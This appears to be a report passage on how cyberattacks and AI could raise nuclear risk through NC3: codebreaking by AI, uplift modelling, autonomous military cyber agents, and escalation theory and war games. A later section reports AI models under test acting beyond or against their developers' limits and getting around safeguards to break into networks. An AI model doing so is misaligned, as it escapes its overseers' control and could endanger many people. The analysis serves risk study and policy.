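The effects of a cyberattack on nuclear communications depend on which links it cuts. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer distinguish the links between leaders and commanders, between operators and weapons, and between rival governments. Cutting off leaders from commanders, or operators from weapons, could stop a country from retaliating. If rival governments couldn't reach each other, they would lose a way of checking a suspicious warning. In one Nuclear Threat Initiative scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely report of incoming missiles during a political crisis and cannot reach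 their American counterparts to ask about it.

The main safeguard is to have many different communication routes. The United States uses land lines, satellites and very long radio waves that reach submerged submarines, and it keeps analogue routes as well as digital ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can serve as a flying command centre, and the E-6B aircraft relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles. Unal and Lewis caution that the country has only a few mobile systems to fall back on if the fixed ones fail.

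In October 2010, a hardware failure cut off launch crews in Wyoming from fifty nuclear-armed Minuteman missiles, about a ninth of the US land-based missile force at the time. The crews took between 45 minutes and an hour to restore contact. Nobody had attacked the system, and no crisis was under way.

Airborne launch control exists for this sort of failure. Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026) describes a September 2026 exercise in which operators aboard an E-6B sent test commands to missile sites in Montana without launching anything. The Air Force runs similar simulations about twice a year. They test whether the back-up works after crews have prepared for months, but switching to it during an unexplained outage would be harder.

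Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that a cyberattack could have caused the 2010 outage. That may be so, but one fault in one squadron is weak evidence of what an attack could do to the whole force. Submarines and bombers were unaffected, and they use different links. An attacker would have to defeat several of these links at about the same time to prevent retaliation. But losing contact with one squadron might be enough to frighten a government that was already expecting an attack.

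An attacker could also cut nuclear communications unintentionally, because some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The AEHF satellites, for example, carry protected communications for both. Lin describes a war in which Russia or China attacks shared systems to weaken US conventional forces, and US leaders suspect that their nuclear forces are the real target. This scenario is the clearest case of entanglement on the hacking path. It is also easier to imagine than a plot to provoke a launch, because armies have an ordinary reason to attack communications early in a war.

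Governments could promise to leave each other's nuclear communications alone. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought such an agreement would be essentially impossible to verify, and hard to reach while nuclear and conventional systems are so closely integrated. They suggested separating the two instead, which would take years and need constant checking for accidental connections.

Doubt about the weapons themselves could have a similar effect to losing contact with them. In one NTI scenario, an adversary hides malicious code in weapon components. Even if the code never ran, finding it in a crisis would leave leaders wondering what else was faulty. A false claim to have planted such code could have the same effect if leaders believed it.

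### Stolen information

Unlike the other effects, theft of information has been recorded around nuclear programmes. Intruders do not have to reach the launch system, because companies and laboratories hold weapon designs, staff records and maintenance plans, some of it on ordinary office networks. Unal and Lewis list breaches at the US defence contractors General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman in 2010 and a significant attack on Lockheed Martin in 2011. According to a Royal Australian Air Force training summary, a later Chinese attack targeted the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads.

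A contractor's files are also less well protected, because they depend on everyday measures such as encryption, access controls and monitoring rather than on air gaps and launch codes. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that the nuclear agency had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices in its main computing environment, which includes computers used for weapons design.

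Stolen data could help a later attacker or convince a government that it could destroy a rival's forces before they fired, although the data alone cannot launch a missile. The more immediate danger is that the victim mistakes the theft for sabotage, because spies and saboteurs use the same kinds of access. Lin points out that nobody can be sure of an intruder's purpose until the planted software does something.

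In another of Lin's scenarios, the United States discovers Russian or Chinese intruders in NC3 during a crisis. The intruders want reassurance that Washington is not preparing to use nuclear weapons, but American officials fear they are there to disable the US arsenal. The intrusion then raises the risk of US nuclear use, which the spies were trying to assess. Stealing information therefore matters more to the path from hacking to nuclear war than its direct effects suggest, because spying is common and a government may discover it at any time.

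### What official reviews have found

In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. The board knew of no technical approach that would fully protect them. Five years later, the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review described nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as "assured and effective" while acknowledging new vulnerabilities. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that "assured and effective" could only be a judgement about one point in time.

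Authorised test attacks support the more pessimistic view, at least for weapons systems in general. Lin summarises tests in which Pentagon teams used simple tools. In one case they got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Security measures kept out remote users but not insiders or people close to the equipment, and staff sometimes detected the testers but did nothing. Programme officials still insisted that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. NC3 may well be better protected than the average weapon, but the tests are a reason to discount general assurances from the people responsible for a system.

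Congress has since required the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year and to develop defences based on specific threats, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of weapons, command systems and early warning, to look for ways a cyberattack or other fault could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Williams argues that AI may undermine both assumptions as it enters intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, even where people keep formal control of the launch decision.

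The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), which began in January, examines whether the Pentagon has effectively reduced cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems, but no findings appear to be public yet. The same office completed the *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which covers command after a nuclear attack, but classified all of it and released no redacted version.

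A public audit by the inspector general found that the Air Force had made progress in fixing cyber weaknesses at sites the Pentagon considers critical, MeriTalk reports. But some high-risk flaws remained unresolved because of staff shortages and poor communication. The audit did not specifically cover NC3.

Outsiders therefore cannot determine how secure the American system is. Officials who can see the evidence have a reason to sound confident, because deterrence depends on rivals believing that the weapons will work. Critics have less reason to be reassuring, but most of them cannot see the current test results. The public record is enough to reject the claim that NC3 cannot be hacked, but not to show that someone has already compromised it or to put a number on the chance that someone will.

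### Old hardware and new networks

The United States is replacing much of NC3, and specialists disagree about whether this will make it safer from hackers. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion maintaining and modernising the system from 2025 to 2034. Much of the existing equipment is old, and so are the forces it serves. Davis, of Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators that the Minuteman III had been on alert for 55 years.

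Lin makes the most careful case for keeping old equipment. The existing command system has never failed catastrophically, and engineers have corrected faults as they appeared. A replacement has no such record and will probably do more, which requires more complicated software and gives attackers more places to attack. Lin is particularly worried about combining nuclear and conventional command, which adds complexity and entanglement.

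There is also pressure to build quickly. STRATCOM leaders have called for rapid prototypes of new technology and a system that can adapt to new threats. Lin answers that security slows development and adds nothing the user notices, so a rushed programme tends to neglect it. Lin also considers commercial software firms a poor model because customers buy their products more for usefulness than for robustness.

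Supporters of modernisation can reply that old systems are not necessarily secure. Unal and Lewis point out that the designers of the first nuclear command systems gave little thought to malicious hacking, and adding modern parts to old equipment can create unexpected weaknesses. They want engineers to build in security from the start. The accidents of 1980 and 2010 were hardware failures, which are likely to become more common as equipment ages and spare parts run out.

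An old command system that hackers cannot reach is still of little use if a few missiles can destroy it. *Report Release Webinar*, a panel discussion by Mahnken, Edelman and colleagues (2026), presented the case for putting NC3 first in nuclear modernisation because Russia and China pose a growing threat of "decapitation", an attack that kills or cuts off a country's leaders.

Old equipment that once operated alone is increasingly joining networks anyway, according to UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*. Bernstein (2026), in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, reports that defence leaders are now trying to secure legacy hardware. UA.News reports that the Pentagon aims to begin introducing "zero-trust" protection for weapons systems in 2030. Under zero trust, a network keeps checking users and devices instead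 of trusting everything already inside it. The work is slow. A Coast Guard official said that certifying a gun system takes fifteen years and that some hardware changes require opening a ship's hull.

Both sides have a point, but age is probably the wrong thing to argue about, because a new system could be small, separate from conventional forces and easy to test, while an old one could have accumulated so many connections that nobody fully understands it. Lin's strongest point is the warning against unnecessary functions and connections, which applies to old and new systems alike. Lin also recommends identifying the few functions that NC3 cannot do without and building an independent back-up for them.

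Lin would run the old and new systems side by side until the new one has proved reliable. Engineers could then compare how the two respond to the same events, but running both would be expensive and leave two systems to defend. As the 1979 alarm suggests, engineers would also have to keep test data well away from live warning screens during the changeover.

Delays may force a long overlap in any case. GAO's 2026 review found that Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III, still has serious problems with cost, schedule and design, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026). Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* reports that the Air Force plans to field the missile in 2033 and may add new digital radio links for its command system between 2031 and 2033. Until then, the old missiles will have to stay in service while attackers' tools improve.

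Better computers alone will not remove the risk. NTI and Lin both argue that changes in nuclear policy can compensate for some of the remaining weakness, above all by giving leaders more time to decide. Giving up launch on warning would give technicians time to examine a suspicious alarm, though Lin accepts that it could make the threat of retaliation somewhat less credible.

### What outsiders know about other countries

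Almost all of this evidence is American. Unal and Lewis found very little public information about NC3 cybersecurity in the other eight nuclear-armed states, and NTI's study group left those states for a later phase of its work. Outsiders also do not know how much of Perimeter, Russia's back-up launch system, is automated today. A retired Russian missile officer said that during the Cold War it needed a crew to carry out the launch.

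The source of a country's components is another unknown. Unal and Lewis report that Russia was thought to have relied on domestic computer hardware until it began importing some. North Korea has depended heavily on foreign parts. Investigators who examined debris from a rocket it launched in 2012 found components from Britain, the United States and South Korea. Foreign parts could give outsiders a way to interfere, but their presence in a rocket doesn't show whether the system that would carry a North Korean launch order contains them too.

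Secrecy may protect a nuclear command system by keeping attackers from learning how it works, but it also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes and leaves rivals guessing how a government would interpret a fault. An estimate of the hacking risk based on American evidence therefore can't just be multiplied by nine to cover all the nuclear-armed states. Some arsenals may be safer because their warheads are in storage or their equipment is simpler. Others may have no second type of sensor to check the first against, and no equivalent of the American audits.

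## What AI changes for attackers and defenders

Most expert assessments of NC3 security date from 2018 to 2021, before AI models could find serious software flaws on their own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software that researchers tested it on, including several widely used encryption programs.

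Those flaws were programming mistakes in code that implemented sound mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had also found a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method.

### Codebreaking by AI

The weakness was in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. An Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography assigned several Mythos agents to it. They found and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One agent dismissed the key idea as unworkable before another worked out how to use it.

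The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. Breaking the smallest version was supposed to take about 2^64 operations and now takes about 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that nobody had deployed HAWK and that its designers withdrew it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. More than one company's models can therefore do this kind of work.

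Other results support this. In a test of 191 codebreaking tasks, five AI models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit key for RSA, one of the most common encryption methods. This took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The 2,048-bit keys that banks rely on are far harder to break.

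On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main new standards for resisting quantum computers. Three support the security of lattice systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the fourth describes an attack that would need a quantum computer and more than 2^1000 operations. A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack takes vastly more computation than known methods. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems.

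Other discoveries are more worrying for systems in use today. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods, and nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curve cryptography are affected, according to Gongora in *Digital security*.

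Officials and the companies agree that the public faces no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". This assessment is more reassuring for bank accounts than for NC3, whose most likely attackers are other governments.

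### What broken encryption would mean for NC3

The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of "national security systems" to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. These systems include military command and control and weapons equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for such systems, Matishak and Martin report. This suggests that the agency was not sure the systems were free of them.

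An attacker who broke the encryption on a communications link could read its traffic. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later, so a future breakthrough in breaking encryption could also expose messages sent today. Such a breakthrough would increase the theft of information, which is already the most likely effect of hacking on nuclear forces.

Equipment often checks a digital signature before it accepts new firmware, the software built into a device, so an attacker who could forge signatures could install malicious code. MeriTalk reports that the NSA wants operators to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures because the signature checks can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Military equipment stays in service for decades, so a weak check could remain in use that long.

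Neither ability would let an outsider launch a missile. The attacker would still need a connection to intercept traffic or deliver a false update. Launch crews also check each order against codes printed on sealed cards kept in safes, and codebreaking can't reveal those codes. AI codebreaking therefore probably raises the risk of theft, false data and cut communications much more than the risk of a forged launch order. This assessment is uncertain because governments do not publish which algorithms protect which NC3 links.

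### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI helps attackers and defenders find the same flaws, so the advantage depends on who finds them first and how quickly defenders fix them. The flaws most useful against a military network are those a government has found and kept secret, because nobody else knows to fix them.

Defenders gain the most when they find a flaw before anyone depends on the software, as happened with HAWK. For software already in use, someone has to check each report, write a repair and install it everywhere. Anthropic acknowledges that AI models now find bugs faster than people can process them. Checking a discovery can take longer than making it. Mythos took a week to find a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

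The people who run NC3 may also be slow to defend it with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, who thought that organisational and regulatory obstacles held back defensive AI more than technical ones. Security staff already face more alerts than they can handle, and many must explain and document each automated decision. These obstacles are probably worse in nuclear command, where changes to equipment need lengthy testing, whereas an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

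The experts at the meeting judged that AI had so far improved attackers' existing techniques without transforming them. That judgment predates Mythos Preview and is now out of date for finding software flaws. The experts also expected that as AI helps defenders close technical holes, attackers would shift from exploiting code to deceiving people with more convincing phishing messages and impersonation. This forecast may hold up better.

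### How researchers measure uplift

Finding flaws in a laboratory does not measure uplift, the extra attacks or better odds that AI gives attackers, since a real attack also requires a target, a way in and a reason to attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated uplift for nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one they multiplied four quantities:

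Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps with a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. The steps included getting in, moving between computers and stealing data. They assumed that every step had to succeed, so they multiplied together the chances of each step succeeding, given success at the step before.

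They first filled in the numbers for a world without useful AI, drawing on incident records, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI of a given ability, as measured by two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

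Experts, rather than a formula, turned benchmark scores into chances of success. They looked at the hardest task an AI could complete and judged how likely an attacker with that AI would be to manage a particular step. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again.

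The estimates went into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The arrows run from the benchmark scores to the other quantities, including the number of attackers and the chance of completing each step. A computer picks an expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible annual losses in dollars, with and without AI.

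Small gains at each step of an attack multiply. If an attack has three steps, with success chances of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If AI raises those chances to 70, 60 and 60 per cent, it succeeds about 25 per cent of the time. If attackers also try twice as often, the expected damage is about five times as high.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than skilled ones. It helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. An AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk significantly further, and the AI models of late 2026 are probably much closer to that level.

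The exact figures are weak, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them. Nine human experts gave estimates, but only for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the others, an AI model simulated five experts. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

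### From ransomware to an isolated military network

In the model by Murray and colleagues, criminals who use ransomware to lock a victim's data and demand payment get in through an application that anyone can reach from the internet. The most sensitive NC3 computers should have no such entrance, so an attacker would need an insider, a compromised supplier or a forgotten connection. Neither benchmark tests whether AI can help find or create such a route.

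AI also works best on software that it can examine and attack repeatedly, and both benchmarks provide such a target. The design of a missile-warning computer is secret, so an attacker without stolen plans or similar equipment would have little to practise on.

More attempts also help a ransomware gang in a way they would not help an attacker of NC3, because the gang can try thousands of companies and profit from the weakest. NC3 is a single, closely watched target, and each failed attempt may alert its defenders.

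There is also no base rate to apply the uplift to. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past so that they could start from historical rates, but the public record contains no confirmed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Even a large uplift might leave the risk small. For example, a tenfold increase would raise a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The harm would depend on how leaders reacted and can't be expressed in dollars.

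The espionage model comes closer to NC3, since its targets include defence contractors, but Murray and colleagues had to describe its steps broadly because the methods of leading states are often unknown. Two other models cover attacks that spread from office computers to industrial controls, as an attack on a power station might. The evidence on uplift therefore applies much more to the contractors and utilities around NC3 than to NC3 itself.

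### Military agents aimed at power and water

A cyberattack can move states toward war without reaching a nuclear network. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn about AI systems that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They expect governments to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to disrupt civilian life gives a state power over its rivals.

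Dubber and Lazar also think that some governments will want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. This might especially appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They fear that such incentives will lead governments to deploy agents before testing them fully. Unlike a runaway drone, which eventually needs fuel and ammunition, a runaway program can copy itself and keep running.

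They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent. By their account, AI tools could already handle six of the seven stages in a standard description of a cyberattack, from gathering information to controlling a compromised computer remotely. The weakest stage was the last, in which the agent must decide for itself how to achieve its mission. Much of their evidence came from demonstrations of single stages, so a complete weapon was further off in 2025 than that count suggests. Progress in AI since then has probably narrowed the gap.

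The case that states will want these agents is stronger than the case that states will lose control of them. A government has good reason to fear a program that could spread to its own power grid. A dead hand also deters only rivals who know about it, and those rivals can then look for it. But governments have rushed to build dangerous weapons before, and they could do so again despite these concerns if they believed others were ahead.

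Dubber and Lazar treat AI control of nuclear weapons as a separate danger from AI-enabled hacking, and one that nuclear-armed states say they want to avoid. Hacking could still add to the nuclear danger if it caused a long blackout in a nuclear-armed country, which could feed a social crisis or cut off power that nuclear command, control and communications depend on. Attackers already target civilian services. Gongora reports that Britain's prime minister said AI had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

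### States, criminals and AI acting alone

AI's effect on the hacking path depends on who uses it. Better tools mostly increase an attacker's skill, but attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also requires access and a motive.

| Attacker | Access to NC3 | Skill | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading nuclear state | Best: spies, suppliers and years to prepare | Already high; AI adds speed and scale | Espionage, or disabling forces in a war |
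| Smaller state or terrorist group | Limited | AI could add a great deal | Occasionally, to set two nuclear powers against each other |
| Criminals | Poor, but good access to companies and utilities | AI adds to it, though old methods still work | Money |
| AI acting without orders | Whatever its network connections allow | Could match the best human teams | Hard to predict; perhaps a shortcut to completing a task |

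Leading states remain the most capable attackers of NC3, and AI may change their chances least because they already employ skilled people. Criminals could benefit more from AI, but they have little to gain from attacking a missile-warning network. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting noted that criminals already make plenty of money with familiar techniques. They are more likely to add to the danger by accident, for example by shutting down a power company during a crisis.

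AI probably makes the most difference to a smaller state or group that wants to provoke a war between others but has lacked the skill. Such an attacker would still need access. It could also steal a powerful model instead of building one. According to the Federation's experts, many AI companies protect their models more like start-ups than like holders of national secrets.

An AI acting alone is the hardest case to assess. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. The Federation's experts warned that some training methods can teach a system to get around safeguards that block its goal. Such an AI could break into a network even if its goal had nothing to do with war.

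An AI intruder would most likely reach ordinary internet-connected systems, since it would start with no spies inside a military base. If it did reach a military network, investigators would struggle to tell whose it was. A government that discovered the intrusion during a confrontation would probably suspect its rival first.

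## How disrupted command could lead to a decision to launch

For a fault in a command system to start a war, leaders have to decide what caused it and then decide that using nuclear weapons is better than waiting. No government has ever used nuclear weapons in response to such a fault, so the evidence comes from theory, games with human players, and the history of cyberattacks on other targets. Most theorists expect attacks on NC3 to make nuclear use more likely. The games and the history are more reassuring, but neither closely resembles an attack on a nuclear state's command system during a war.

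### Conventional attacks that hit nuclear systems

Entanglement, the sharing of systems by nuclear and conventional forces, makes inadvertent escalation more likely. The main example in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) is the American early-warning system, which also supports missile defence in a conventional war, so China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack it. Even a limited attack could leave the United States less able to tell whether a nuclear strike was on its way.

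Acton describes three pressures that could follow:

- Crisis instability is the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing the ability to use them.
- Misinterpreted warning occurs when the victim takes a conventional operation for the first stage of a nuclear one. Washington might conclude, for example, that Moscow was disabling missile defences to clear the way for its warheads.
- The damage-limitation window is the period in which a state thinks it could still destroy many of its enemy's nuclear weapons before they fly. If its sensors and communications are failing, it may fear that the window is about to close.

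Only crisis instability requires the victim to fear for its own arsenal. The United States could misread an attack on its satellites even if all its submarines were safe at sea. Acton later added that an American attempt to destroy Russia's or China's forces would almost certainly fail. But the United States openly plans for such operations, and political leaders may not know how unlikely they are to succeed.

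Weapons can be entangled too. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines US forces hunting conventional DF-26s and destroying nuclear ones by mistake. Military plans may not allow for such errors. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, armed forces fully expect to attack enemy communications, but their plans ignore the escalation that could result.

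Separating nuclear from conventional systems would help, though it has a drawback. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the effect of an attack depends on the network's layout. If a few large hubs serve both nuclear and conventional forces, they are attractive targets in an ordinary war, and the main danger is inadvertent escalation. If the hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and could be tempted into a deliberate first strike. Many small, separate hubs are safest but cost the most. Schneider draws these hypotheses from network theory and does not test them against cases.

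### Why a fault or a spy can look like an attack

Lin's example of spies discovered during a crisis showed how a victim could mistake espionage for sabotage. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that working out what an intruder's software does takes time, and analysts may not finish before the crisis forces a decision. Even proof that the software can only copy data would not rule out sabotage, because the intruder could use the same security hole to install something destructive. The victim would have to find and close the hole to remove that threat.

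Malicious software can also spread further than its makers intended. A state might aim it at an air-defence network, only for it to reach a nuclear one. Its spread is harder to predict than a bomb's blast because planners can seldom test it on the real target and may not know what else the target connects to.

Some suspected cyberattacks will be ordinary breakdowns. Acton points out that operators may be especially tempted to blame a hacker if they would otherwise be held responsible. Because a good cyberattack leaves few signs, a government could believe it was under attack with no evidence except its rival's reputation for skill.

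A suspected cyberattack is harder to dismiss than a false missile warning. A false warning is disproved within half an hour, when no missiles arrive, but a suspicion that someone has tampered with the launch system can last for weeks.

### Who is responsible

Catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two nuclear states against each other, depends on the victim blaming the wrong country. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) expect attribution to be fairly easy in a crisis because the circumstances leave few suspects, though they warn that a mistake could have severe consequences. But having few suspects makes officials confident even when they are wrong, and an outsider who wanted a war between two states would act when they already suspected each other.

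Some motives make an attacker easier to identify than others. A state that hacks its rival to extract a concession eventually has to say what it wants, which reveals that it was responsible. A saboteur who only wants two other states to fight makes no demands, so it doesn't reveal itself this way.

AI may make the problem worse. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider a future in which confident attribution becomes impossible, which would weaken deterrence because it works only on attackers who think they might get caught. They also warn that an AI outside human control might be impossible to threaten.

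Uncertainty about who damaged a network is also a reason to wait, because the president does not know whom to strike. Misattribution becomes dangerous mainly when something else, such as a missile warning that leaves little time to respond or fear of losing the arsenal, makes waiting seem worse than acting on a guess.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Analysts often call this fear "use it or lose it". In the extreme case, a government launches as many weapons as it can before it loses the ability to. Acton considers a limited nuclear strike, meant to frighten the enemy into stopping, more likely. A frightened government might also respond without using nuclear weapons, by issuing threats or moving its mobile missiles out of their bases, but these steps would make later nuclear use more likely.

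Hackers can probably do less than is feared. Acton regards a cyber "kill switch" that permanently disables a country's nuclear forces as fanciful, because states have several command systems and could find non-electronic ways to send an order. At best, an attacker would get a "pause button". A pause could still be useful to an attacker whose missiles were about to hit the victim's silos, and the victim could not know how long it would last.

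Governments seem to differ in how much they worry. Acton quotes two Chinese scholars who say that Chinese analysts are acutely aware of the danger. Russian specialists disagree. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, thought that Russia's nuclear command was probably invulnerable to hacking because of its isolation. Another said that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces, because they might paralyse the whole command system.

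Some precautions against being cut off are themselves dangerous. A state could remove the electronic locks from its weapons for fear that hackers would jam them. It could also authorize lower-ranking officers to launch if they lose contact with the capital, which specialists call predelegation. A local communications failure could then lead directly to nuclear use without any leader having to make a decision during the crisis. The decisive choice would have been to predelegate, possibly years earlier in peacetime.

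### When only one side knows about the break-in

Gartzke and Lindsay think an undetected break-in is more dangerous than a visible one. They start from the theory that wars happen when two sides disagree about who would win. If the two sides agreed, the weaker one would usually do better to make concessions than to fight. Nuclear weapons make agreement easy because a country can reveal its missiles without making them much less effective, so each side can see that war would be a disaster.

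Once a victim learns that an enemy has access to its network, engineers can close the security hole, as they did within weeks of discovering Stuxnet, which had taken years to build. An attacker who has secretly disabled a rival's launch system therefore cannot say so without losing the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

Suppose two such states confront each other over a disputed island. The attacker believes the victim's missiles would fail to launch, while the victim believes they would work. Each therefore expects the other to back down, and both keep escalating.

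The outcome changes if the victim detects a hack, or thinks it has. The table below paraphrases the combinations Gartzke and Lindsay set out.

| What the victim notices | Intruders are inside | No intruders are inside |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High risk of war, because the victim overrates its position | Deterrence works normally |
| A break-in it cannot fix | The attacker may extract concessions, or the victim may strike before it loses its weapons | The rival may gain from a bluff, or the victim may strike out of needless fear |
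| A break-in it believes it has fixed | The balance is restored, but distrust grows | Distrust grows over something that never happened |

They think the risk is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is better able to break in and the weak one is less able to notice. As evidence that governments want such access, they cite CANOPY WING, a secret American Cold War programme. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices.

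Gartzke and Lindsay explain convincingly why secret access is hard to use for deterrence, but they are less convincing on how often anyone could gain useful access. An attacker would have to trust, without a realistic test, that its software would stop nearly every missile, and a single missile that still launched could destroy one of its cities. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the overall risk of nuclear war as minuscule and the increase from hacking as slight. They are sceptical of other claims about cyberwar, which makes their concern about NC3 more persuasive.

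### What players did in war games

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested whether people behave as these theories predict. They ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities, military colleges and elsewhere. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

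The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had an "exploit", a way to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had one against them. The third group learned both things, and the fourth learned neither. The cards described the attack as very likely to work, but for an unknown length of time.

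| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit, was not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Had an exploit, was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable, had no exploit | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent of teams did in the second. Being vulnerable did not push teams into striking first. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no exploit, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained. Some said this was because they doubted their own weapons would work.

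Having the exploit made teams bolder. Among teams that had an exploit in the second scenario, 82 per cent of those that were not vulnerable used it, and 92 per cent of those that were vulnerable did. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described a campaign to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command system. Many players thought a cyberattack was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert.

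Several vulnerable teams also made the situation worse by handing launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automatic systems. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so its neighbour would have started a nuclear war by using the exploit.

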